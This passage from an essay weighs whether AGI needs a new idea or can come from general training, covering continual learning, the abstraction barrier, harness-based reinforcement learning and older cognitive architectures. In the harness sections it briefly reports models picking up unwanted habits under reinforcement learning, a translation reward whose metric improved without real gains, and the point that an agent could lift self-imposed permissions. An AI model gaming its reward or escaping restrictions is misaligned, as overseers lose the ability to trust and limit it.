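Steven Byrnes (2025), an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, thinks the missing idea is in the learning algorithm. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he argues that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models do not have. His evidence is the human cortex, the brain's outer layer, which has about 100 million repeating units. He regards it as more or less a single general learning algorithm. The brain's design has to fit into a fairly small genome, and evolution changed little between chimpanzees and humans. Yet that design enabled humans to invent farming, computers and rockets, which have little to do with life on the African savannah.

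Byrnes thinks AI needs integration work because the core algorithm is still missing. Economists expect people to do a lot of research and development to fit AI into each industry, and many AI researchers expect AI systems to take over that work. Byrnes expects that the right algorithm would make it unnecessary. People can control an unfamiliar robot remotely with the brain they already have, and they improve within hours. He thinks a future AI design could do the same.

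A working brain proves that some algorithm has this ability, but language models might still achieve it in a different way. Byrnes believes they never will, but he acknowledges that he doesn't argue for this in the essay.

Critics who replied to *Foom & Doom 1* also doubted that a simple core would be quick to develop. One pointed out that a thirty-page guide could explain the core of today's language models, yet making them useful took many years. Another argued that evolution works through small changes, so the brain's algorithm must consist of many innovations that each helped a little. Engineers might then be able to add these to language models one by one, with no sharp break between the old approach and the new. Byrnes replied that the cortex is the part that matters and that developers already know about the other useful parts, such as learning from rewards. The disagreement matters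 because Byrnes expects the new kind of AI to go from unimpressive to superhuman with very little further work.

Byrnes names an achievement that would prove him wrong. Groups of people can write a business plan, found a company and build it up to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without help from any higher intelligence. He predicts that language models will never do this without human intervention, whatever harness or extra training they get. No language model is publicly known to have done it so far. The test is slow, though, and an agent could fail it for reasons unrelated to intelligence, such as being refused a bank account.

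### Learning on the job

Byrnes makes a more specific argument in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*. *Continual learning* is the ability to keep improving throughout one's existence, as people do. Most current AI systems lack this ability, as Infinite Faculty's *What are the real problems of continual learning?* points out. Developers train a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, and usually freeze them before release. After that, the model depends on notes. *Teaching AI to learn*, from the news site Transformer, compares the model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his body.

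The main dispute is whether notes are enough. Byrnes suggests an experiment in which researchers train a language model on data without any trace of linear algebra, then put several linear algebra textbooks into its context, the text it can take in at once. He predicts that the model could not solve difficult problems that go beyond the books. Almost every sentence in such a book connects one unfamiliar concept to another, and a reader cannot understand eigenvectors before matrix multiplication, or matrix multiplication before matrices. The model's weights would not change as it processed the books, whereas a student's brain would change as she read them, and sentences that meant nothing to her at first would begin to make sense, though she might need months.

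The argument depends on how a transformer processes text. The network is a stack of layers, and each pass through the stack produces one token, which is a word or part of a word. During a pass, information only moves upwards. The model stores its earlier computations, but a low layer can look up only what equally low layers computed for the earlier text, so it cannot use the stored results of the deeper analysis in higher layers.

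Suppose, for illustration, that a model has 100 layers and needs five of them to look up one new concept and apply it to the next. In one pass, it could then work through a chain of up to twenty new concepts, each depending on the one before. If it had only one pass, it could not work through a subject that requires a longer chain.

A model that reasons in writing, however, gets many passes. Critics of the essay replied that each token the model writes is fed back into the first layer, so writing 1,000 tokens allows up to 100,000 layer steps in a row. They said the model could work out what a matrix is, write down an explanation that suits it and continue from there. Byrnes answered that such notes are only another textbook, which the model has to make sense of again in each pass.

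A model can easily pass on a conclusion that fits into familiar words, but it may lose much of a rich new concept when it has to write it out one token at a time. Experiments are needed to find out how often real work requires many layers of new concepts, each built on the last, and Byrnes says nobody has run the ones he proposes.

There may also be ways to update the weights. One reader of the essay pointed to a method that the company Sakana AI published in February 2026. A second network reads a document and produces a small set of changes to the language model's weights, without the usual slow training. Byrnes does not think this amounts to real continual learning. Such methods also have to avoid catastrophic forgetting, in which an update damages abilities the model already had.

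Continual learning could be less important than it seems. Some of Byrnes's critics argue that AI systems could automate AI research without it, because models already know statistics, programming and machine learning, and many useful discoveries require few new concepts. Developers can also train each new model on what earlier ones produced. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) compares this process to human culture and notes that some people count it as continual learning in the widest sense. The process works poorly for knowledge that never reaches the developer, such as the quirks of one company's private software.

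The claim that this ability is missing would be false if an agent spent months in a job, became much better at it through its own experience, and kept its other skills without anyone retraining it. In January 2026, Hassabis said that the problem "has not been cracked yet" (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*). Progress since then has not settled the matter.

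### The abstraction barrier

*From AGI to ASI*, a report from Google DeepMind, also discusses a possible limit even for a system that never stopped learning. Alexander Lerchner, one of its authors, calls it the *abstraction barrier*. The hypothesis is that AI systems that learn mainly from human thought may be unable to go beyond human concepts. They can recombine ideas such as force and causality at superhuman speed, but they inherited those ideas from people, who had extracted them from the physical world over many centuries. Lerchner bases this on the philosophical view that computation cannot discover a basic new concept without an experiencing agent that connects symbols to reality.

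Genewein and colleagues imagine a model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the scientific knowledge from before Newton. They consider it highly improbable that the model would arrive at general relativity. That seems right, but no single person could have done it either. Physicists took more than two centuries after Newton to develop the theory, and they ran experiments along the way.

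Hassabis has proposed a fairer version, which he calls the Einstein Test. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) describes a test in which a system would learn only what people knew by 1911 and then try to derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Success would be strong evidence against the barrier, but failure would be harder to interpret. Far less text survives from before 1911 than developers use today, so the system might fail only because it had too little to learn from. The test was still a proposal in October 2026.

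The hypothesis also assumes that models learn by imitating human text, which is becoming less true. Genewein and colleagues report that the later stages of training have begun to use as much computing power as the initial training on human text, or more. In these stages, models often attempt artificial tasks and learn from the results, so they can discover things that no person has written down. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo did so on a small scale in 2016, when it found strategies that people had missed in more than 2,000 years of play. Those strategies were less than new concepts, but they did not come from imitation alone.

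Another difficulty is that, as in the argument over penicillin and recombination, people might describe every new concept afterwards as a combination of old ones. No discovery by an AI system could then count as evidence against the barrier. Supporters therefore need to fix a criterion in advance. One option is to check whether scientists adopt an AI system's new concept because it helps them solve other problems.

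Even if the barrier exists, it may not limit AI as a whole to human level. Genewein and colleagues think very many fast copies of a human-level AI working together might still outperform large human organisations.

### What the proofs of 2026 change

The hardest test of the missing-idea arguments came from mathematics. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859 (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Alpöge guided the approach, but he said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

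Genewein and colleagues mention two other successes. One is a proof, made with OpenAI's models, that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. The other is a Lean proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum speed-ups.

These results refute the claim that language models cannot reason originally in formal subjects, since no training data contained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis for Claude to repeat. LeCun's argument about accumulating errors is also much weaker. If each line had a 99.9999% chance of being right and nobody caught the mistakes, the chance of getting all 17 million lines right would be about one in 24 million. Lean caught the mistakes, so they did not accumulate.

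The proof is awkward for Byrnes, who used the Riemann hypothesis as an analogy in 2025. Nobody had solved it despite the million-dollar prize and the promise of lasting fame, so he argued that a simple core of intelligence might also have escaped everyone looking for it. He never predicted that language models would fail to prove the hypothesis, but he expected them to play only a supporting role in finding the next kind of AI, much as a search engine or a programming library would. A model that can outpace a professional mathematician on a problem like this one could contribute much more than a search engine, so if an idea is missing, language models may help to find it.

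The abstraction barrier is harder to judge. The Lean check establishes that the proof is correct, but not whether it contains a new concept or combines known ones in an extremely long and clever way. Before the proof, Byrnes wrote that language models had not come up with useful new conceptual frames, despite their achievements in mathematics. It will take time to see whether mathematicians pick up new concepts from the proof and use them elsewhere.

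The remaining arguments concern physical skill, efficient training and learning on the job, which mathematics hardly tests and which could therefore all still require a new idea. A model can practise on an unlimited number of formal problems without breaking anything, and a computer can mark its answers at once. A robot learning to handle glasses has neither advantage. The proofs also do not show that a model can learn from little data, since Claude had already trained on an enormous amount of mathematics. They do not show that a model can learn on the job either, because one with frozen weights can write a very long proof if its harness keeps track of what it has already established.

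### How far away a missing idea could be

Hassabis expects AGI soon, even though he thinks it may still require new ideas. In May 2026 he thought it almost certain that today's main training methods would be part of the final design, and gave even odds that one or two more breakthroughs were necessary, according to *Demis Hassabis AGI 框架与判断* (2026), a set of notes on two of his interviews. He named continual learning, long-term reasoning and memory as the unsolved problems. He regards longer contexts as a makeshift form of memory, since a million tokens hold only about 20 minutes of live video, whereas the brain replays the day's experiences during sleep and stores what matters. Stellar Moments' *The Cautious Optimist* (2026) adds another missing ability from a talk at Davos, that of coming up with scientific hypotheses and theories.

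Even so, he now expects AGI sooner. At Stanford, he said it would arrive around 2030, "plus or minus a year", and that the leading laboratories could see what else they needed and were working on it. By October his estimate was two to three years, according to Kanchwala's report on his interview with *The Wall Street Journal*. The middle of that range is spring 2029. "I'm updating nearer and nearer," he said. The change is only about a year, and he runs a company that benefits from high expectations. But his definition of AGI is demanding because it requires the full range of human cognitive abilities, and an agent could become dangerous well before it passed the Einstein Test.

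Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* argues that needing a new paradigm does not mean AGI is far off. It lists the landmarks on the way to current language models: neural networks in the 1950s, networks with several layers in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots trained with human feedback in 2022 and written reasoning in 2024. If the missing idea is about as big as the last two, a few years could be enough. But the list makes progress look faster than it was, because people remember recent advances in more detail and include smaller ones. Nobody knows whether the next step is more like written reasoning or more like the neural network itself.

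Genewein and colleagues draw a similar distinction. They report a fairly broad consensus that the present recipe is not enough for human-level AGI. But they describe most of the missing ingredients, including continual learning and much longer memory, as *evolutions* of the recipe that many researchers are already working on. They reserve *paradigm shift* for something like a completely new architecture or training procedure, and consider such shifts almost impossible to forecast.

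Continual learning could still turn out to require either integration or a breakthrough. If developers achieve it by regularly retraining models on selected records of the models' own work, they will have integrated existing methods. If frozen weights and notes fail as Byrnes expects, and retraining keeps damaging old skills, developers will need a learning algorithm that nobody has yet described.

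## The case that general training replaces hand-built integration

People would still have to design continual learning, whether it comes from existing methods or a new algorithm. Supporters of general training expect hand-built designs to help for a time before general training overtakes them.

### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards), gave this view its best-known form in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). His argument, which he bases on 70 years of AI research, runs roughly as follows:

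1. Computing power keeps getting cheaper, so researchers soon have far more of it than when they started a project.
2. Researchers who build their own knowledge of a task into a system get better results at first.
3. Later the system stops improving, partly because the added knowledge complicates it and makes extra computing power harder to use.
4. Search, which means trying out many possibilities, and learning both keep improving as computing power grows.
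5. General methods based on search and learning therefore win in the end, by a large margin.

Sutton wrote about human knowledge rather than integration. His argument applies to integration because a hand-built system contains human knowledge about how a task divides into parts and what each part should pass to the next. Engineers can be wrong about this, and a network that learns the whole task does not have to divide it the same way.

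Sutton's evidence comes from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, which he chose as prominent examples. He doesn't count the cases in which people waited for more computing power and gained little. He also gives no timetable, and he accepts that built-in knowledge helps at first, so the first capable autonomous agent could still be a hand-built one that a simpler trained system replaces later.

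Sutton has doubts about large language models, although people often cite his essay in support of them. In *Richard Sutton*, an interview by Dwarkesh Patel, he said that they use massive computation but also take in a great deal of human knowledge, and that they learn what a person would say rather than what happens when they act. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would make language models another case of the bitter lesson. Patel suggested that a language model could be the starting point for learning from experience. Sutton replied that this is possible in principle, but that in practice researchers become attached to the human knowledge they started with.

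### Speech recognition

A conventional speech recogniser had three main parts. An acoustic model estimated which speech sounds a recording contained, a pronunciation model matched those sounds to words, and a language model estimated how likely each sequence of words was. After "a bowl of", for example, the language model would rate "ice cream" as more likely than "I scream". Developers trained the parts separately, so no part could adapt to the errors of the others.

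Neural networks first replaced individual parts of this chain. Researchers then tried end-to-end learning, which trains one network to map inputs directly to outputs, in this case sound to letters. The single network was less accurate at first, with a word error rate of 10.3% in *Listen, Attend and Spell* (2015), against 8.0% for Google's best conventional system.

In *State-of-the-art Speech Recognition With Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (2017), Chiu, Sainath and colleagues reported that a network replacing three parts of the conventional system had an error rate of 5.6% on voice searches, compared with 6.7% for that system. The network took up 0.4 gigabytes, while the three parts took up 7.2.

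Chiu and colleagues reduced the error rate from 9.2% to 5.8% through six changes to the network and its training. They used the same 12,500 hours of recordings throughout, so extra data cannot explain the improvement. Sutton would not object to such changes, since he said in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* that AI needs "fancy algorithms" as long as they scale with computing power. But if general training includes such algorithms, it is hard to distinguish from a series of small breakthroughs.

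The last improvement, from 5.8% to 5.6%, came from re-ranking the network's best guesses with a separate language model, a step kept from the conventional system. That model took up 80 gigabytes, so the comparison of 0.4 with 7.2 gigabytes leaves out the largest component. It helped because it could learn from text that had no matching recordings, whereas the network's only training text was the transcripts of its audio.

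In *Direct Acoustics-to-Word Models for English Conversational Speech Recognition* (2017), researchers at IBM trained a network to turn sound directly into whole words. It needed orders of magnitude more data than traditional systems to train reliably. Its error rate on a standard set of telephone conversations was 13.0%, against 9.6% for a similar network that recognised speech sounds and used a language model. Nevertheless, end-to-end models, which use a single network, had become the most prominent approach by 2023, according to Prabhavalkar, Hori and colleagues in *End-to-End Speech Recognition* (2023).

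### Machine translation

Machine translation developed in a similar way. Phrase-based systems split a sentence into short phrases, looked up possible translations of each, and used a language model to help choose and order them. Researchers first added neural networks to these systems as components. Networks that translated whole sentences by themselves were slow, handled rare words badly and sometimes left out part of a sentence.

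Wu, Schuster and colleagues largely overcame these problems in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016). When people compared translations of simple, isolated sentences, the new system made 60% fewer errors on average than Google's phrase-based one. *Fine-grained human evaluation of neural versus phrase-based machine translation* (2017) reports that other neural systems also significantly outperformed phrase-based ones in eight of the nine language directions they entered at a 2016 competition.

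The network now chose and ordered phrases, but people still wrote rules for using it. Google's system kept several partial translations at once and scored each one. One rule corrected the score for length, and another favoured translations that covered every word of the original. The developers also chose to split rare words into smaller pieces, so that "feud" became "fe" and "ud".

### Go

The version of AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 combined three main components. One network suggested moves, and it learned first from games between human experts and then from playing against itself. A second network estimated who would win from a given position. A tree search used both networks to explore possible continuations.

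In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced the two networks with one and trained it without human games. Their program, AlphaGo Zero, started by playing random moves. In each position, the network suggested moves and the search looked ahead from them, usually finding better ones. Training then adjusted the network to suggest those better moves immediately, so it absorbed part of what the search had discovered. The improved network made the next search stronger, and the cycle repeated.

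After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero beat the 2016 program by 100 games to none. A larger version trained for 40 days. Silver and colleagues then compared the programs on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games:

| Program | Human games in training | Search during play | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, network alone | No | No | 3,055 |
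| AlphaGo of 2015 | Yes | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo of 2016 | Yes | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | No | Yes | 5,185 |

AlphaGo Master is the most informative comparison, because it used the same basic algorithm and network design as AlphaGo Zero but added human games and hand-designed features. It lost to AlphaGo Zero by 89 games to 11, as expected from Sutton's argument. But without search, AlphaGo Zero's network was slightly weaker than the 2015 version of AlphaGo. Search added more than 2,100 Elo points, so the network had learned only part of what search does.

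AlphaZero, the next program, also kept its search. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, removed features specific to Go and trained a separate network for each of three games. In 100 games of chess against Stockfish, a leading program, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It examined 80,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, because its network had learned which moves were worth exploring. That training took a large amount of computation, with 5,000 specialised chips generating practice games.

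The same paper complicates Sutton's account of chess. Sutton attributes Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Garry Kasparov to massive search, but Deep Blue also judged positions by features that people had designed. Search and hand-built knowledge worked well together for twenty years before learning replaced the hand-built part.

### Absorption in language-model agents

Engineers first made language models act as agents by using prompts and external code. They passed tasks to separate planning programs or prompted the model to reason step by step. For tool use, they built a harness that made the model alternate between writing a thought, choosing an action and reading the result.

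*Beyond Pipelines* (Sang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers moved these functions into the model. OpenAI's o1 learned to plan through large-scale reinforcement learning, and its successor o3 learned when to use tools. DeepSeek's R1 learned to reason from rewards for its final results, which greatly reduced the need for people to supervise each step. Google's first Deep Research agent followed a sequence of search and writing steps designed by engineers, but OpenAI trained its version to plan the research itself.

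Sang and colleagues argue that imitation could not have achieved this, because examples take too long to produce. A person can label a photograph in seconds, but recording every search, dead end and revision behind a research report takes far longer. With reinforcement learning, developers only need a way to judge the result. The model can then learn habits that nobody demonstrated, including bad ones. Cognition reports in *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* that its coding model learned to keep working for more turns on hard problems, but also to check its own work too much.

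As models improve, parts of the harness become unnecessary. An engineer at Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish work early when it seemed to be running out of context, so the harness had to clear the context and start a fresh agent with notes from the previous one. Claude Opus 4.5 largely stopped finishing early, so the engineer removed the resets. With Opus 4.6, the engineer also stopped dividing the work into short stages, but kept a planner, because the model attempted less without one, and an evaluator, because it still helped on the hardest parts.

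Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (July 2026) reported that the company had cut over 80% of the standing instructions in its coding agent, Claude Code, for its newest models, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. But Claude Code had also gained tools and an automatic memory, so its harness had not necessarily shrunk.

### How training inside a harness works

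The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor, a coding software company, took an existing model, Kimi K2.5, and trained it further on code. Cursor then used reinforcement learning in the same harness that customers use, where the model could read and edit files, run commands and search the web.

Suppose the task is to repair the online shop's discount codes. The model makes several separate attempts, each of which may involve dozens of tool calls. The training system scores each result and calculates

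advantage of an attempt = its reward − the average reward of the group

If two of eight attempts pass the tests and earn 1 point each, the average is 0.25. The successful attempts have an advantage of 0.75 and the others −0.25. Training then makes the actions in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely. A useless step in a successful attempt also becomes more likely, but over thousands of tasks, useful steps appear in successful attempts more often. If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the task.

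Composer 2 also learned to manage its own context this way. When an attempt gets too long, the model writes a summary and continues from it. The final reward applies to the summary as well, so training favours summaries that keep the information the model needs later. These led to fewer errors and used far fewer tokens than summaries from a separate prompt.

Cursor found that reinforcement learning raised both Composer 2's average result and its best result from several attempts on tasks kept out of training. This suggests that the model learned to solve problems it previously could not. Some researchers suspect that reinforcement learning only makes a model choose more reliably among solutions it could already find, but in that case the average should rise while the best of several attempts stays about the same.

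Cursor has also used real customers' reactions as rewards, releasing an improved model as often as every five hours. This comes close to learning on the job, but the company updates the weights and pools the experience of many users.

### Where the model ends and the harness begins

A model's advantage in its training harness can depend on trivial details. *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026) shows this on simple web tasks. A trained model had learned the harness's format along with the task, so reversing the order in which the harness listed information reduced its success rate from 85.0% to 19.2%, even though the best action stayed the same in every case.

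The paper expresses an agent's performance as

performance = ceiling of the harness − mismatch of the model

The ceiling is the best result that a harness allows, and the mismatch is what the model loses through poor decisions within it. Suppose a familiar harness has a ceiling of 90% and a mismatch of 5 points, while a new one has a ceiling of 95% and a mismatch of 25. The agent scores 85% in the old harness and 70% in the new one. If further training in the new harness cuts the mismatch to 5 points, the agent scores 90%. In the paper's experiments, whenever a new harness raised the ceiling but scored lower at first, the agent beat the original after further training. Comparing harnesses with a fixed model can therefore understate what a new one makes possible.

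To reduce this dependence, developers train models in many harnesses. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes small harnesses with interchangeable parts, and the *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes varying whether the model sees its full history, a recent portion or a summary. *Harness-S* (2026) uses varied harnesses to deliberately train the model to do what a harness would otherwise do for it. When the model fails in its usual harness, modified versions can help it succeed, and training then teaches it to succeed without the modifications. The improvement carried over to Claude Code and to OpenClaw, a general-purpose assistant harness, but the model still scored lower in both than in its usual harness.

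### The work that training leaves to people

A supporter of integration can reply that developers still do the integrating, only earlier. They have to choose the tools, build the practice environments and decide what to reward. Cursor penalised Composer 2 for creating to-do items and leaving them unfinished. When the model began to put long passages of reasoning into code comments, or to use only the command line, the developers added rewards to correct it.

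The choice of reward can determine whether training helps. Google's translation team tried reinforcement learning with an automatic measure of translation quality as the reward. Scores on that measure improved, but human judges saw no corresponding improvement in the translations. This problem doesn't arise in Go because the rules define winning exactly, but no such rules exist for running a company or doing good research.

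Khurram Javed, who founded a company with Sutton, makes a related criticism of synthetic training data in their interview with Sequoia Capital. He asks who would generate the data if all the engineers at the leading laboratories went on holiday. To train a drone to navigate by echolocation, for example, experts would have to work out what realistic data looks like. Javed wants agents to learn from their own experience instead, which would remove the need for experts to design the data, although somebody would still have to define success.

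Training also leaves permissions and long-term storage to the harness, as Guo and colleagues note. A model can learn to ask before deleting a file, but a restriction it could lift itself would not restrain it. This is a good argument that safe agents will still need a harness, but a weaker one that capable agents will be hard to build, because permissions limit what an agent can do, and storage is cheap and widely available.

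Building environments and rewards is the more serious obstacle to general training, but people may not have to do all of this work themselves. Researchers have already automated some harness design. *HarnessCompass* (2026) automatically improved a harness using GPT-5.4, then tested it with a different model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose success rate rose from 70.0% with a minimal harness to 73.8%. The gain is small, and designing a harness is easier to automate than deciding what to reward an agent for, because the designer can test each version on tasks that already have a scoring method.

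## What cognitive architectures and large integration programmes achieved

For about forty years before language models, researchers tried to build general intelligence by joining parts they had designed themselves. Some worked on a *cognitive architecture*, a fixed design that joins memory, perception, reasoning, learning and action into one system. Others ran large programmes that combined the work of many laboratories. None of them produced a general agent, but the reasons matter more for the integration view than the failure itself. A project that failed because its parts were weak or its computers slow might succeed today, but better parts alone would not help if good parts failed because nobody could connect them or because the system could not learn.

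### How Soar makes a decision

Soar, which Allen Newell worked on until his death, dates from the early 1980s and is still in use. *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022) explains how it works. *Working memory* holds the agent's current perceptions, goals and intermediate results. Long-term memory holds the agent's skills as *production rules*, each of which carries out its actions when its conditions match the contents of working memory. Soar has two other long-term memories, one for facts and one for past experiences.

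Soar chooses one *operator* at a time, which can be a physical action, such as moving forward, or a mental one, such as adding two numbers. Suppose a robot has to reach another room. One decision cycle has five phases:

1. **Input:** Soar adds what the robot's sensors detect to working memory.
2. **Proposal and evaluation:** All the rules that match fire in parallel. One rule proposes an operator for each door the robot could go through, and other rules compare or reject the proposals.
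3. **Selection:** A fixed procedure picks the best operator.
4. **Application:** The rules for that operator fire and create a command for the motors.
5. **Output:** Soar sends the command, and the cycle starts again.

Now suppose the robot can see two doors and has no rule for preferring either. In Soar, this is an *impasse*. Soar creates a subgoal, a separate workspace in which the task is to choose between the doors, and runs the same decision cycle there. The robot simulates going through each door, finds that the left one leads closer to its destination, and records a preference for it. That settles the original choice, so Soar deletes the subgoal. An impasse also arises when no rule proposes anything, or when the chosen operator is too abstract to carry out directly. For instance, to fetch a cup, the robot has to remember where the cup is, go there, pick it up and return. Because Soar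 handles all these cases with the same decision cycle, it needs no separate planning module.

Soar also learns from the impasse, through a process called chunking. It traces which facts about the original situation the reasoning depended on and makes them the conditions of a new rule, whose action is to prefer the left door. Next time, the rule fires without the robot having to repeat the reasoning. AlphaGo Zero's network learned from its search in a similar way. But chunking only speeds up conclusions that the agent could already reach. If the robot doesn't know what lies behind the doors, it has to explore or ask someone.

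### ACT-R and the Common Model

The other most widely used architecture, ACT-R, aims mainly to reproduce how people think, including how long they take. Soar's developers care more about building capable agents. Laird (2022), in *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar*, traces most of the differences to a few design choices:

| | Soar | ACT-R |
|---|---|---|
| **Working memory** | No fixed size | A fixed set of buffers |
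| **One step** | Choose and apply an operator, using many rules | Fire a single rule |
| **When rules give no answer** | An automatic subgoal | No automatic subgoal |
| **New rules** | Summarise all the reasoning in a subgoal and work immediately | Merge two rules that fired in sequence and take over only after repetition |

An ACT-R agent's buffers hold so little that it keeps moving intermediate results into long-term memory and retrieving them. It retrieves items more readily if it has used them often or recently. These properties make ACT-R good at modelling the limits of human memory, but engineers who use it for practical tasks often have to add special buffers.

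In 2017, researchers who had worked on ACT-R, Soar and a third architecture, Sigma, described what the three have in common. In their *Common Model of Cognition*, perception, action, skills and factual knowledge are separate modules that communicate through working memory. The mind repeatedly selects one small act, about every 50 milliseconds in people, and learns as a side effect. Planning and language have no modules of their own and are supposed to emerge from long sequences of these acts, provided the agent has the right knowledge.

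The model's three creators wrote in The Conversation that it describes communication between brain regions more accurately than leading models from neuroscience. In *Two Problems Afflicting the Search for a Standard Model of the Mind*, Bello and Bringsjord object that the model has a glaring omission and that the standard of evidence for convergence is too low. The second objection is serious because the architectures did not develop independently. Soar, for example, took its method for ranking memories from ACT-R. Despite the agreement about the modules, Laird reports that nobody can automatically convert a Soar program into an ACT-R program, or the reverse.

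### What the architectures could do

*A Review of 40 Years in Cognitive Architecture Research*, by Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2016), gives the broadest picture of the field before language models. They estimated that about 300 architectures existed and studied 84 that had been built and applied to at least one practical task, 49 of which were still active. The average project was about 15 years old.

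Kotseruba and Tsotsos found more than 900 applications of cognitive architectures. Over a third reproduced psychology experiments, such as the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, in which a stack of discs is moved from one rod to another. Nearly a quarter involved robots, which typically searched for brightly coloured objects in tidy surroundings. Some of these objects had barcodes to make them easier to recognise. Almost half of the architectures had no vision at all, and only seven had any creative abilities.

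Most architectures did not accumulate abilities, which is the most important finding for the integration view. Researchers built a separate model for each new task, with its own settings or knowledge. An architecture might therefore have dozens of successful applications, although no single agent built on it could do more than a few of them. One exception, called SPA, could perform eight unrelated tasks without changes to its settings or knowledge.

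Soar has one of the strongest records. In the 1990s, its largest agent, TacAir-Soar, flew every type of US tactical air mission for jets and propeller planes in simulation, and talked to others in standard military language. It now has over 8,000 rules. A later agent, Rosie, learned more than 60 games and puzzles from instructions in English. A teacher explains the goal, the legal moves and any special terms, such as "captured", and Rosie can generalise from a single lesson.

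Laird rated Soar on 15 abilities that he considers important for human-like agents, giving it eight marks of "yes", five of "partial" and two of "no". The two "no" marks were for a sense of self and common-sense knowledge, and language was rated "partial". After 40 years of work on Soar, Laird wrote that "it feels like there are essential elements that are still missing". He suspects that the ratings are too generous, because showing an ability on several tasks does not show that it works on all of them. He most misses an agent that can "bootstrap" itself from its built-in knowledge to competence in many fields. Without close human guidance, Rosie makes little progress and cannot form new abstract concepts.

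This evidence suggests that gaps in learning, along with weak perception and language, limited these systems. Poor integration is a less convincing explanation, since Soar's memory, planning and learning worked together in many agents. Slow computers don't explain the limits either, because Soar agents could search memories containing millions of items and still decide within 50 milliseconds. Faster computers would have let them use their knowledge more quickly, but the agents had no general way to turn extra computing power into more knowledge.

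### OpenCog and Hyperon

Ben Goertzel and his colleagues expected more from the connections themselves. In their system, OpenCog, the thinking processes share one memory, the Atomspace. Goertzel describes it as a network in which a single link can join more than two items. A reasoning process can store a half-finished argument there, and another process can search it for a pattern that helps. This sharing is meant to produce cognitive synergy.

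The results have been modest. Kotseruba and Tsotsos list a virtual dog that played fetch, built on OpenCog's predecessor Novamente, and a program that sorted documents by their authors and citations, built on the related design CogPrime.

Goertzel's team then began to rebuild the system as Hyperon. *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023) describes the main change as a new programming language, MeTTa, whose programs are part of the Atomspace. A program can therefore inspect and rewrite itself or other programs in the same way it changes any other knowledge. Hyperon reached an alpha release, an early version for developers, in 2024. No Hyperon agent is publicly known to have shown general ability.

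It is unclear what limited OpenCog, because no well-known experiment has compared its processes working together with the same processes working alone. The processes may have been too weak to help one another, or they may have been unable to do so through the shared memory.

### Strategic Computing

Strategic Computing tested integration on a much larger scale. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, spent about a billion dollars on it from 1983 to 1993. The historians Alex Roland and Philip Shiman describe the programme in *Strategic Computing* (2002). Its planners imagined a pyramid with better chips and new parallel computers at the bottom, which would run general software for vision, speech, language and expert reasoning. At the top were three military applications: a driverless vehicle for the Army, an assistant for Air Force pilots and a battle-planning system for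 the Navy.

The plan scheduled advances on every level at once, so each level depended on inventions that did not yet exist at the level below. For example, the planners estimated that the vehicle would need an expert system firing about 7,000 rules per second. Typical systems of the time fired 50 to 100, so the plan assumed a speed-up of roughly 70 to 140 times.

The layers were never integrated as planned. Computer designers built parallel machines that were hard to program, while many AI researchers kept writing software for specialised workstations. The contractor for the driverless vehicle had to deliver demonstrations, so it began with commercial hardware. In 1985 the vehicle followed about a kilometre of road at roughly walking pace. It became faster over the next two years, but shadows and changes in the light could still cause errors in its vision software. In the late 1980s DARPA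 cut back its AI work and shifted the emphasis to fast computers.

Roland and Shiman conclude that the goal of machine intelligence gave the research a common focus but did not solve the problem of coordinating it. This is evidence that the projects were poorly connected. But better management could not have given the vehicle a vision system that worked in all light, because nobody had one. Weak components were therefore the main cause of the shortfall, and too little computing power made them weaker. Since the components never reached the planned standard, we can learn little from the programme about whether good ones would have been easy to connect.

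### CALO and Siri

DARPA tried again in 2003 with an office assistant called CALO, short for "Cognitive Assistant that Learns and Organizes". The research institute SRI International led the project, which involved about 300 researchers at more than 20 institutions over five years. CALO was supposed to sort email, schedule meetings, take notes, prepare documents and track its user's tasks. It was supposed to improve by watching its user, without a programmer changing its code.

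Evaluators tested CALO every year by comparing a version that had learned from people using it for office work with one that had not. The comparison was a good way to isolate the effect of learning, and it showed that CALO improved with use. However, it could not show whether CALO was more helpful than ordinary office software, because both versions contained the same parts and connections.

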